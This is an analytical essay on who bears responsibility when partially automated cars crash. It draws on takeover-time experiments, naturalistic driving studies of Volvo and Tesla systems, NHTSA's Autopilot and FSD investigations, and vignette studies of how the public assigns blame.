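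If the obstacle had been a person, these 21 people couldn't have excused themselves by pleading ignorance in the ordinary sense, because they had been told what the car couldn't do. But they had also spent half an hour learning from experience that it needed no help, and they were watching the road, as supervisors are supposed to. More than a quarter of a group of ordinary drivers made the same mistake, which makes it look less like a personal failing and more like something the manufacturer should expect.

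The other 55 avoided the obstacle, so the task was possible. If a user hits something similar while reading a phone, an attentive person would probably have avoided it, but we couldn't be certain. When people say that a user's inattention killed someone, many of them mean something stronger than that the person would probably have lived if the user had been paying attention.

### A manoeuvre that has not yet gone wrong

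In most takeover experiments, the danger is obvious once the driver has seen it, as with a garbage bag in the road, or an alarm signals it, and researchers start timing at that moment. When the driver has to think about what to do, it is much less clear when timing should start. In the case of the van, the driver cannot tell even from the first movement of the wheel how much room the car will leave.

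Suppose the user can tell only 15 m before the van that the car will not cross the line. At 50 km/h the car needs 12 m to stop, so the user has 3 m, or about 0.2 seconds, to press the brake, and nobody can react that fast. In using 1.3 seconds so far, we have assumed that the user recognises a bad decision from the first movement of the steering wheel.

People also tend to let a sudden manoeuvre happen. *Do you trust me?* reports a study in which participants spent a couple of hours in a seemingly automated car on public roads. When the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard, most participants did not intervene. The researchers conclude that these participants trusted the car, but did not ask them about trust. Another possible explanation is that the participants had no time to form an opinion. The car was right to swerve, so not intervening did no harm, but a user who doesn't intervene because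 there is no time to judge a swerve will also let a bad one happen.

The safest supervisors on the Swedish test track acted before they knew whether the car would. A user could do the same in traffic by taking over whenever a cyclist and a parked vehicle come into view together. The user could then make the decision five or ten seconds earlier, instead of having to make it in 1.3 seconds. But users would have to do much of the driving themselves, and few people buy an automated car to do that. Users whose car has passed a thousand cyclists without trouble will see little reason to take over.

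### Steering together or stepping in

The user could also keep steering throughout. In a simulator experiment, George and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the work during overtaking. Overtaking involves judgments such as when to pull out, how much room to leave and when to move back in.

The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at TU Delft. They wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push against their hands. The car drove along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook nine slower vehicles in under two minutes, while five others came towards it. Participants had no working pedals. Each of them drove once manually and then eight times with automation, four times in each of two modes:

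- With *shared steering*, the automation and the driver turn the wheel together all the time. The driver can feel where the automation wants to go and push against it.
- With *traded control*, one of them steers at a time. The automation lets go when the driver pushes on the wheel, and takes over again gradually once the driver has stopped pushing for more than a second.

In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers reacted faster with shared steering, by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. They also kept more time between themselves and a collision, and needed less force. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from the method, since the researchers used a different sign in each mode to detect the driver's response. The researchers also built simple versions of both modes, without the warnings that a commercial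 system might have.

After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. With shared steering, they felt safer and more in control, understood the car better, and felt more that they were working with it. George and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had not predicted them and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

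Participants felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference between the two. They did not feel more responsible when they corrected the car more often or steered it further from its planned path. George and colleagues think that being told of their responsibility beforehand was enough for people to accept it, even if the system limited what they could do. If so, how responsible a user feels is weak evidence of how responsible they are. Charlie, who expected to feel mostly responsible even for a crash he had been watching for, may be an example.

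Feeling in control can also be misleading. Contrary to what the researchers expected, participants who reacted later to the motorcyclist tended to feel more in control. The researchers suggest this may be because a late reaction calls for a bigger correction, which people notice more. Participants also felt that the car understood their intentions better when it resisted them less, but it was following a recorded path and could not respond to their intentions. A design for meaningful human control therefore can't rely on asking users whether they feel that the car is following their reasons.

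In written comments, one participant reported feeling less responsible when shared steering forced the car into certain moves, and another when traded control left them nothing to do with their hands. Dull, straight roads had a similar effect.

The experiment tested only part of overtaking, because participants had no brake and could choose how to pass but could not wait. The failure was also an obvious one, steering into a motorcyclist, so we don't know how well participants would have told a tight but acceptable gap from one that was too small.

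Still, shared steering would help with open decisions in a way that faster reactions alone would not. Beside the van, the user could hold the car a little further out from the start, without first deciding that the car is making a mistake. The distance to the cyclist would then be partly the user's choice, which would give the user more control over the pass and a larger share of the responsibility for it.

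### Warnings, monitoring and practice

*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports the most encouraging result. Nobody crashed when the test-track event was repeated with a car that did all the driving and requested a takeover before the obstacle appeared. All the participants who used this kind of automation, on the track or on public roads, managed to take over. However, for up to 15 seconds after the request, they looked at the road less than manual drivers did, partly because they were looking at the instruments.

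In the few studies that directly compared types of warning, people took over about 1.4 seconds faster after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual one. Other research that Banks and colleagues review suggests giving drivers 7 or 8 seconds to take over. At 50 km/h the car covers 111 m in 8 seconds, so to give that much time it would have to identify the problem at the van from more than 100 m away.

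A car can warn its user only about what it identifies as a problem. It can ask for help when its sensors fail or it reaches the end of a mapped road. But if its software rates a pass of 80 cm as acceptable, it won't issue a warning, and the user will find out only by watching it happen. Warnings therefore help users of conditional automation much more than they help a supervisor whose standard for how close is too close differs from the software's.

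Monitoring drivers might show earlier that they are at risk of crashing. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) analyses the behaviour of 54 of the test-track drivers before they reached the obstacle. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road ahead too little, fixed their gaze too narrowly on the middle of it, or responded slowly to reminders. About 70 percent of those who crashed had looked at the road too little. A car could use such signs to decide when to slow down or end the automation. Reminders alone were not enough in this experiment, because they got people to look but not to act.

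Practice seems to work better than instruction. People took over about one second faster the second time they had to do it in an experiment, whereas classroom training did not stop participants from crashing on the test track. But someone who has just had an emergency in a simulator probably expects another, unlike a user whose last one was six months ago.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel may also help more than the test-track results suggest. Pipkorn and colleagues note that it could help when the car steers the wrong way, because the driver may push back by reflex. They cite an experiment in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road had to put their hands back on the wheel, and more of them then corrected a car that drifted out of its lane. A car that passes a cyclist badly is more like one drifting out of its lane than one heading for a bag in the road.

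### From the laboratory to the road

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected took place in a real car. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so participants may feel less urgency and respond more slowly than they would on the road. Pipkorn, who tested people on a track and in traffic, could not confirm the severe delays that simulator studies had found after automated driving. However, her participants received a takeover request, which a driver supervising the car may not get.

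Other features of the experiments make drivers look better at taking over than they are. Participants know they are being observed and often suspect that something will happen. Many perform several takeovers in a row. The averages usually exclude participants who never reacted, although they would have had the worst crashes in real traffic. Few studies examined fatigue or alcohol.

For these reasons, the comparisons are more reliable than the exact times. We can be fairly confident that a phone slows people down and that a sound helps, but it would be a mistake to argue in court that a driver who had 3 seconds should have coped because the average is 2.7. Many attentive people are slower than average, which is why Banks and colleagues warn designers against relying on averages. It is safer to use the figures to question whether a driver had enough time. If a user had only 1.3 seconds to stop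 the car, and even groups in urgent situations needed 2.25 seconds on average, a claim that any attentive person would have prevented the crash needs strong evidence from the crash itself.

The sessions were also short. The Delft participants drove for about 14 minutes in the main experiment and the Swedish ones for 30 minutes before they met the obstacle, whereas owners use the same system for years. Owners may learn where it makes mistakes and take over before it gets there, or they may stop watching because it makes so few.

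## How drivers behave in automated cars on real roads

Researchers can study how people supervise an automated car over weeks of use by lending them one with cameras in the cabin and filming their ordinary trips. These *naturalistic driving studies* involve no staged emergencies, but the drivers choose when to switch the automation on, which makes it harder to tell what the automation changed.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit organisation, ran two such studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

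### A month with a Volvo

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) followed 29 Boston-area commuters who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts reviewed video of highway driving and noted when drivers were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

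| Share of time on such activities | Weeks 1–2, driving manually | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving manually | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (before both updates) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (between the updates) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (after both updates) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

IIHS told the public in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that all three groups of drivers were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. But groups A and B were more distracted with it only in the last two weeks. At first they were less distracted with it, perhaps because they did not yet trust it.

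The percentages are also based on very different amounts of driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so 24.7 percent is about nine minutes, and a few instances of eating a long breakfast while driving could account for it. Group C used it for about 26 hours, so its figures are more reliable. But the researchers had recruited this group because its members drove more on highways, and had changed the training. Groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits and the conditions it was designed for, while group C heard about its benefits. If the training made the difference, what a manufacturer tells its customers matters a great deal, but nobody can separate the effect of the training from that of the other changes.

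Another problem is that drivers choose when to use the automation. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may switch on Pilot Assist to do so. In that case, the automation didn't create the wish to eat, though it may have made the driver willing to act on it.

### Learning when to nudge the wheel

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month each to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Together they drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot. At that time Autopilot monitored attention only through a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, a grey icon and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen. If the driver still did nothing, usually for about 15 seconds, the car began to beep. If the driver continued to do nothing, the car eventually slowed down and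 locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers triggered 3,858 reminders. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders that stopped at the silent first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before the car would beep. In the time around first-stage reminders, the share drivers spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points.

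The reminders were also a poor test of attention. In about half of the cases with usable video, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder began but was not turning it enough to prevent the reminder. Drivers could stop a reminder with a knee or by rolling a dial on the wheel. The message also drew their eyes to the central screen, where it appeared. They looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before a first-stage reminder and only 56 percent during it. These reminders lasted three seconds on average, more than twice as long as the user has to stop the car at the van.

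Sixteen reminders ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, three others had the remaining four, and ten had none. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip.

Mueller and colleagues analysed only the moments around reminders, so we don't know whether these 14 people watched the road less over whole trips. They also did not compare Autopilot with manual driving. The Volvo study compared automated and manual driving, but only on highways, where a user rarely has to judge how much room the car is leaving a cyclist.

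### Hazards in plain view

Most lapses of attention end harmlessly, and studying those that don't requires crash records. In August 2021 the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of Autopilot after several crashes involving first responders. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off.

In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of these crashes. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, between two and five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in only eight. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes for which investigators had records of the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

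People in urgent takeover experiments needed 2.25 seconds on average, so most of these drivers probably had enough time, unlike the user at the van. That supports blaming them, but investigators measured when a driver could have seen the hazard, not when a supervisor should have realised that the car would not respond to it. On the Swedish test track, 28 percent of drivers hit an obstacle even though they were looking at it. Crash records also leave out drivers who looked up in time, so we can't tell from these figures how often supervision fails.

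In another 111 crashes, the car left its lane after the user turned the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering, apparently without realising it, while the car continued to control its speed. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off. It is hard to say that these users knowingly neglected their task, because they apparently didn't know they had gone from supervising to driving.

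NHTSA put much of the responsibility on Autopilot's design. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and concluded that this gap "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Autopilot did a lot of the driving but checked the driver's attention only weakly, and drivers crashed even after passing its checks. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched off. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves, which makes it easier to stay involved. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

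The investigation did not establish how often Teslas crash on Autopilot. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and, according to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police report.

### A recall and two more inquiries

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, about two million, and conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent and, according to Teslarati, suspended drivers from using automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

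Four months later, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), it listed 20 crashes of the same kinds after the update and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Because users can switch off such a safeguard, it will mostly protect those who are careful.

By then many owners were using FSD, and two more inquiries followed. One began in October 2024 and concerns driving in fog, dust and glare. It covers 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By March 2026, when the regulator moved the inquiry to a more advanced stage, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes investigators had reviewed, FSD failed to detect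 that its cameras could not see properly, or gave no warning until immediately before the collision. In some of them, it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

The users could presumably see the fog or glare, but they could not see that it was impairing the cameras. A cautious user might take over in any fog, but one whose car has already driven through fog without trouble has some reason to think that it can do so again. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla how much time passes between a warning and the system switching off. The inquiry was still open, and the letter referred to an "alleged defect".

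What Tesla knew also matters. It began work on a better way to detect poor visibility in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By its own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

The other inquiry, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million vehicles and concerns cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. By December the regulator was looking into 62 complaints. According to Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, while regulators say that many drivers in accidents reported no warning before the car behaved erratically. Both can be true, because a driver who has been told to always be ready may still get no warning that the car is about to run a light.

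Outsiders can check little of this. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, using federal records that had much of their information blacked out. Earlier that year, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents in the visibility inquiry, nearly all of them either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction.

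### Distraction in Chinese news reports

For *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched media reports from January 2015 to August 2025 and found 4,669 crashes in which the driver was using Level 1 or Level 2 automation. They used a language model to extract the details and compared these crashes with 324,869 others. Distraction was a factor in 28.7 percent of the crashes with automation and in 9.8 percent of the others.

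These figures are shares of crashes, and nobody knows how far people drove with and without automation, so we can't conclude from them that automation triples distraction. Suppose that ordinary cars have 100 crashes, 10 of which involve distraction. If automation prevents 65 of the other 90 and none of these 10, then 10 of the remaining 35 crashes, or 29 percent, involve distraction. The share almost triples even though nobody has become more distracted and crashes have fallen by 65 percent.

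The reports are also a skewed sample. Journalists prefer severe and unusual crashes, so they are more likely to cover a driver who was watching a film while the car steered than one who misjudged a bend. If nobody mentioned the automation, the crash counted as an ordinary one. Brake trouble also appeared more often with automation (48.0 against 26.1 percent), perhaps partly because drivers who fear liability have a reason to blame the car. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of these drivers reacted late or found the automatic braking too weak, and that their brakes had not failed.

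Many reports gave no details, and the table of contributing factors covers only 2,258 of the crashes with automation. The two groups of crashes also happened in different circumstances, with about 65 percent of those with automation occurring at night, compared with 29 percent of the others. Level 1 includes cars that only control their speed, so some of these drivers still had to steer. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the factors as confirmed causes. Their figures are a reason to look for better data on distraction, but we can't use them to determine how much distraction automation causes.

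### Careless drivers or careless design?

After an earlier study of Autopilot drivers, the Cars.com article *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds* asked whether drivers were misinformed about the technology or looked away despite knowing better.

There is good evidence that many drivers knew they should pay attention. Drivers in both month-long studies had about an hour and a half of training before they started. The Tesla drivers let fewer reminders escalate as the weeks went by, so they could respond when they had something to lose. Most of them never had a lockout, while one driver of the same model had twelve (though software versions varied because Tesla sent out updates during the study). If the design alone caused distraction, we would expect the drivers to differ less.

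A manufacturer, however, can predict that people will do what a system rewards. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that if you train drivers to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "then that's exactly what they'll do". The regulator found that Autopilot differed from its competitors in ways that made inattention easier. But Volvo's drivers also looked away, even though its system has a more modest name, "Pilot Assist", so marketing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Part of the problem may be common to all cars that do most of the driving and leave a person to supervise.

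Users can accept, as Charlie did, that they have to supervise the car and still think that looking away does little harm. Mueller and colleagues cite surveys in which drivers considered activities such as phone use safer with partial automation than without it. This may even be true for a glance of a few seconds on an empty motorway, and every glance that ends well makes the belief more convincing. Someone who acts on it chooses to look away, knowing that they should supervise, but underestimates the danger, partly because of how the car has behaved.

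For this reason, "foreseeable misuse" is a better description than either reading alone. The user is at fault for the misuse, and the manufacturer is at fault for failing to guard against misuse it could foresee. A driver supervising the car who picks up a phone is at fault even if the design made it tempting. A company whose system accepts a knee on the wheel as proof of attention is also at fault, even if most of its customers are careful. The design is a better excuse for users who did not know that the automated steering had switched off or that the cameras had stopped detecting the road.

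### Evidence that could separate the two

The most direct test would be to randomly assign drivers to cars that are identical except for the attention monitor, the system's name or the training drivers receive. If distraction varied greatly between versions, the manufacturer's choices would explain much of it. The Volvo study came close to this by accident, but too many things changed at once to separate their effects.

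The 2023 recall brought new warnings to two million cars while their owners mostly stayed the same, so researchers could also compare how often the same people looked away before and after it, on the same kinds of road. They would need cabin video or similar records, along with the distance driven in each mode. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD, with Autopilot and in manual driving, but only from July 2024, which is too late to cover the period before the recall.

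An average of 33 percent does not show how distraction is spread among drivers. Everyone might look away a third of the time, which would suggest a problem with the system's design. Or a third of drivers might hardly watch at all, which would suggest that the fault lies with them, though a manufacturer could still be expected to lock the worst of them out of the system.

Finally, researchers could ask users, before anything has gone wrong, what they expect the car to do, and then film them driving. If those who understand the car's limits look away from the road as often as those who don't, ignorance is a poor excuse. Statements made after a crash are much weaker evidence, because the driver then has a reason to say the car gave no warning and the manufacturer has a reason to say it gave plenty.

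## Whom the public blames after a crash

People who hear about a crash on the news have little of this evidence. After the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but there turned out to be no evidence for it. Awad, Levine and six co-authors recount this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). They wanted to know whether the press had been unfair to one driver or whether people generally blame the human in such cases.

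Psychologists study whom people blame by having participants read *vignettes*, short invented stories, and then rate how much each party is to blame. A researcher can change one detail, such as whether a person or a computer was steering, and see whether the ratings change.

### When both drivers make a mistake

Awad and Levine report five studies with about 4,900 US participants. Most of the stories involve a car with a main driver and a backup driver who watches and can override the main one. Each driver can be a human or a machine. In *single-mistake* cases, the main driver correctly stays in lane and the backup wrongly steers into a pedestrian. In *double-mistake* cases, the main driver fails to steer away from a pedestrian and the backup fails to step in.

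The stories appear in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper. In the one closest to partial automation, a "robocar" is carrying its only passenger, Hank, along a mountain road when it detects a man walking in its lane. It tries to brake, but the brakes fail, and it stays in its lane even though the other one is empty. Hank could override it, but he "decided to not override", and the man dies. Hank isn't distracted, and the story contains no mention of time pressure.

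When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver. They rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings because they were similar. In Study 1, a human backup who wrongly took over scored 86.9 and a machine backup that did the same scored 83.9, while main drivers who had done nothing wrong scored below 25.

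In double-mistake cases, the machine got off more lightly. These are the average ratings from Study 1, which had 786 participants:

| Main driver and backup | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

Across several arrangements of driver and backup, participants in both Study 1 and Study 2 rated humans about 17 points higher overall than machines that had made the same mistake. When the machine drove and the human was the backup, as in a partially automated car, the gap was 15.5 points in Study 1 and 10.7 in Study 2.

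The table also shows that the gap arose because people blamed the machine less when its partner was Hank. Its rating as main driver was 57.2, compared with an average of 68.0 for the two machines that drove together. People didn't blame Hank more for having a machine as his partner. He got 72.7 as its backup, while a person backing up another person got 74.0. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for the system, but here the system was blamed less without the operator being blamed more.

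Study 2 added cars with only one driver. A person driving alone got 75.7 points of blame for failing to swerve, and a machine driving alone got 75.6. A machine with a human backup got 59.5.

### Other stories and other participants

Study 3 turned the story into a dilemma in which the car could hit either one pedestrian or five. When both drivers chose to hit the five, participants rated the human only 3.6 points above the machine. All the ratings in Study 3 were close together, though, so this small gap doesn't mean that people judge dilemmas almost even-handedly. In single-mistake cases, making the worse choice added only 12 points to a driver's rating, compared with 58 in Study 2, probably because somebody died either way. In both studies, the extra blame for being human was about 30 percent of the extra blame for making the worse choice.

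The questionnaires may also have differed. The paper describes Study 3 as otherwise identical to Study 2, but its tables imply that each participant gave eight ratings per story in Study 3 and four in Study 2.

Awad and colleagues have interpreted Study 3 in two ways. In the earlier version of the paper, they included people who had rated the car's programmer, used a slightly different statistical model and found no reliable difference between human and machine. They concluded that the pattern might not extend to dilemmas. In the published version, they left out the programmer ratings, found the 3.6-point difference and concluded that the pattern might extend to dilemmas. Because the result depends on these choices, it is weak evidence of how people divide blame for unavoidable harm.

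Studies 4 and 5 presented double-mistake stories as newspaper articles and asked only about blame. The gap was 10.7 points among 375 people from Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace that had supplied the earlier participants, and 2.6 points among 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population. The set-up was the same, so the difference probably comes from who took part. Awad and Levine point out that 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the user more than the car or its maker, but the subgroups overlap because each participant belongs to several. The 2.6-point gap is unlikely to be chance in a sample of 2,000, but it is far smaller than 17 points.

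Even a small difference in blame might matter. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, argue that journalists and neighbours influence what people think. If people tend to adopt the majority view around them, who gets the most blame may matter more than the size of the difference. This is plausible, but Franklin et al. did not test it.

### Blame for a lapse

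Hank decided not to act, but most real supervisors who fail miss something or react too late. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues asked whether people make allowances for such failures. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded twelve who failed attention checks.

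Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose partially automated car has driven without trouble for a long time. The car encounters an unknown situation and prompts Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn does not, and the car crashes. In one version, Robyn has been watching closely. In each of the other four, Robyn has been looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

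Participants rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were for the accident, again from 0 to 100. They rated the car about 65 points below Robyn and the manufacturer about 56 points below. Distraction added about 10 points to Robyn's rating but did not change the ratings of the car or the manufacturer.

Participants recognised that a distracted Robyn would be less aware of the situation and less able to take control. Yet those who thought Robyn less able did not hold Robyn less responsible. This makes sense for the podcast and the news, because Robyn was already at fault for choosing to look away. But participants held Robyn about as responsible when Robyn's mind had wandered, which was not a choice. The difference between chosen and unchosen distraction was about 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Some participants may have missed the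 contrast, since they gave similar reasons in both cases.

(The study is a poor test of whether longer daydreams attract more blame. The holiday daydream was supposed to be the long one, but in the wording that the paper prints, it too lasts only "a few seconds".)

It is harder to explain why participants still held Robyn mainly responsible when the story described Robyn as paying full attention. The story does not state how many seconds Robyn had to react. A reader who imagines ten seconds will think that Robyn froze, while one who knows that groups in urgent takeover experiments needed 2.25 seconds on average may wonder whether Robyn could have reacted in time. Most participants had little experience to go on, since 201 of the 250 rarely or never drove with partial automation, and the researchers did not tell them how it affects drivers. The few who mentioned human limitations, such as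 slow reactions, held Robyn less responsible.

We can't compare these gaps of 65 and 56 points directly with the 17 points in the robocar studies. Awad and Levine asked about blame and causation, whereas Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was and deliberately left the word open to interpretation. Someone who gave Robyn 90 points may have meant only that taking over was Robyn's job. The cars also behaved differently. Hank's robocar made a fatal choice, but Robyn's car asked for help, so participants may have thought it had done what it should.

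People may be more sensitive to a lack of control when they experience it themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a support system let the person choose from all six or only four, two or one. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with only one option felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

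The researchers warn that designers might therefore add choices of no real use. An override that a driver has 1.3 seconds to use could have a similar effect, though people overseeing a drone on a screen may feel differently from people in a car.

### Users who are not driving at all

In Study 2, participants gave the passenger in a fully automated car about 30 points in both kinds of case, so people seem to blame users for more than supervising badly. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may see passengers as accepting some responsibility by getting into the car. But such low ratings are hard to interpret, because participants also gave nearly 18 points to the car or its maker when a person steered an ordinary car into a pedestrian.

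*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants. The experiments compared three people whose vehicles injure a pedestrian in the same way: the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three controls the vehicle, but participants held the users of the driverless cars more responsible than the taxi passenger. This was true in both China and South Korea, whether participants imagined themselves as the user or judged someone else, and whether or not the user was in the car.

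Participants didn't think these users had more control than the taxi passenger, but did expect them to foresee more of what might happen. That is reasonable to expect of an owner, who chose the car and could have read about its record. It is harder to defend for a robotaxi passenger, since people who order ordinary taxis also know that cars sometimes hit pedestrians. Perhaps the taxi passenger gets less blame because there is a driver to blame instead.

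*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an earlier study by Zhai's group in which people held the human less responsible the more automated the car was, partly because they thought the human had less control. But merely being able to override the car seems to matter a lot. Beckers and colleagues cite research in which people shifted responsibility to the car or its maker if the user could not override it, but held users who could override it about as responsible as ordinary drivers.

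Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who might one day work in a self-driving ambulance that does not require anyone on board to steer or use the pedals. Asked who would be most responsible if it crashed, 21 chose the crew on board, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department.

For emergency runs, the numbers were 19, nine and six. Ambulances are exempt from some traffic rules on these runs, which leaves more decisions open. The staff trusted the automated ambulance less with them, yet 30 of the 34 named the same party both times. The 18 who chose the crew both times assigned it about 85 percent of the responsibility.

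These people were judging their own kind of work, so they were not shifting the blame onto others. They may have been thinking of their professional duties. The questionnaire did not describe the crash or specify whether the crew could have intervened, and 34 people at one station are not a representative sample of the profession. One participant would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

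### Why the machine gets less blame

A general reluctance to blame machines does not explain these results. In single-mistake cases, people blamed a machine about as much as a human. In two studies by Franklin and colleagues, with 198 and 317 participants, people read stories in which either a person or an automated car drove alone and made the same mistake. Overall, they blamed the car more, although they thought it more likely to make a mistake. The researchers suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard.

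People showed little leniency towards Robyn, but they did make allowances for difficult situations. In the second study, drivers of both kinds averaged about 73 points out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. One unfamiliar situation the researchers mention is having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle, which is an open decision.

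The five studies do not consistently support another explanation, that people blame whoever had the last chance to prevent the harm. In a partially automated car, this is usually the user. If the explanation were right, a machine would get more blame as the backup than as the main driver. It got less in the first two studies, and being the backup made no consistent difference across all five.

Foreseeability fits what participants wrote about Robyn. Many of them argued that drivers choose to use such a car, should know what the manual requires of them and should not get distracted. But foreseeability does not explain why participants blamed the machine less when Hank was in the car, since a manufacturer can foresee a failure to swerve just as well with him there.

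People may look first for a person who did something wrong, and blame the machine fully only if they find nobody. The machine then gets full blame if it drives alone or overrides a blameless human, and less only if a human has also made a mistake. Awad and Levine mention research suggesting that people prefer to explain an event by somebody's voluntary act rather than by a physical cause. They did not test this explanation, and they say the reason remains unknown.

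### A bias or a judgment about roles?

People were right to blame Hank, who in the story could have prevented the death and decided not to. The machine's lower blame rating looks like a bias, because the machine did the same thing whether its backup was a person or a computer. Hank's fault does not cancel the machine's, and participants could have given both 100 points.

Participants gave a human driver with a machine backup 77.7 points, slightly more than they gave a driver with a human backup, so they treated having a backup as an excuse only for the machine. One could defend these ratings by arguing that a company is entitled to rely on the human backup it provides for, but a human driver should then be equally entitled to rely on a machine backup.

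A low blame rating for the car would not be a mistake, because a car can't deserve blame. But some participants rated the company, which can deserve blame, and their ratings were similar.

The ratings of Robyn are harder to assess. Beckers and colleagues think drivers' responsibility should match their ability to control the car. They call the mismatch in their results a *culpability gap*, in which the driver gets more of the blame than is reasonable. But a driver's responsibility can exceed that ability when the driver was already at fault, as with a drunk driver or the Robyn who was reading the news.

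The objection is much stronger for the versions of the story in which Robyn was watching closely or Robyn's mind had wandered. Participants were right if they meant that taking over was Robyn's job, because a supervisor has that role even when performing it badly. But blaming Robyn for the crash assumes that Robyn could reasonably have prevented it, and little in the story suggested that.

### From survey ratings to jury verdicts

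Even if every participant had given Robyn 100 points, that would not show that Robyn deserved blame, because whether a driver could have stopped a car does not depend on what participants believe. The stories also present as fact things that people dispute after a real crash, such as whether the user saw the danger and chose to ignore it.

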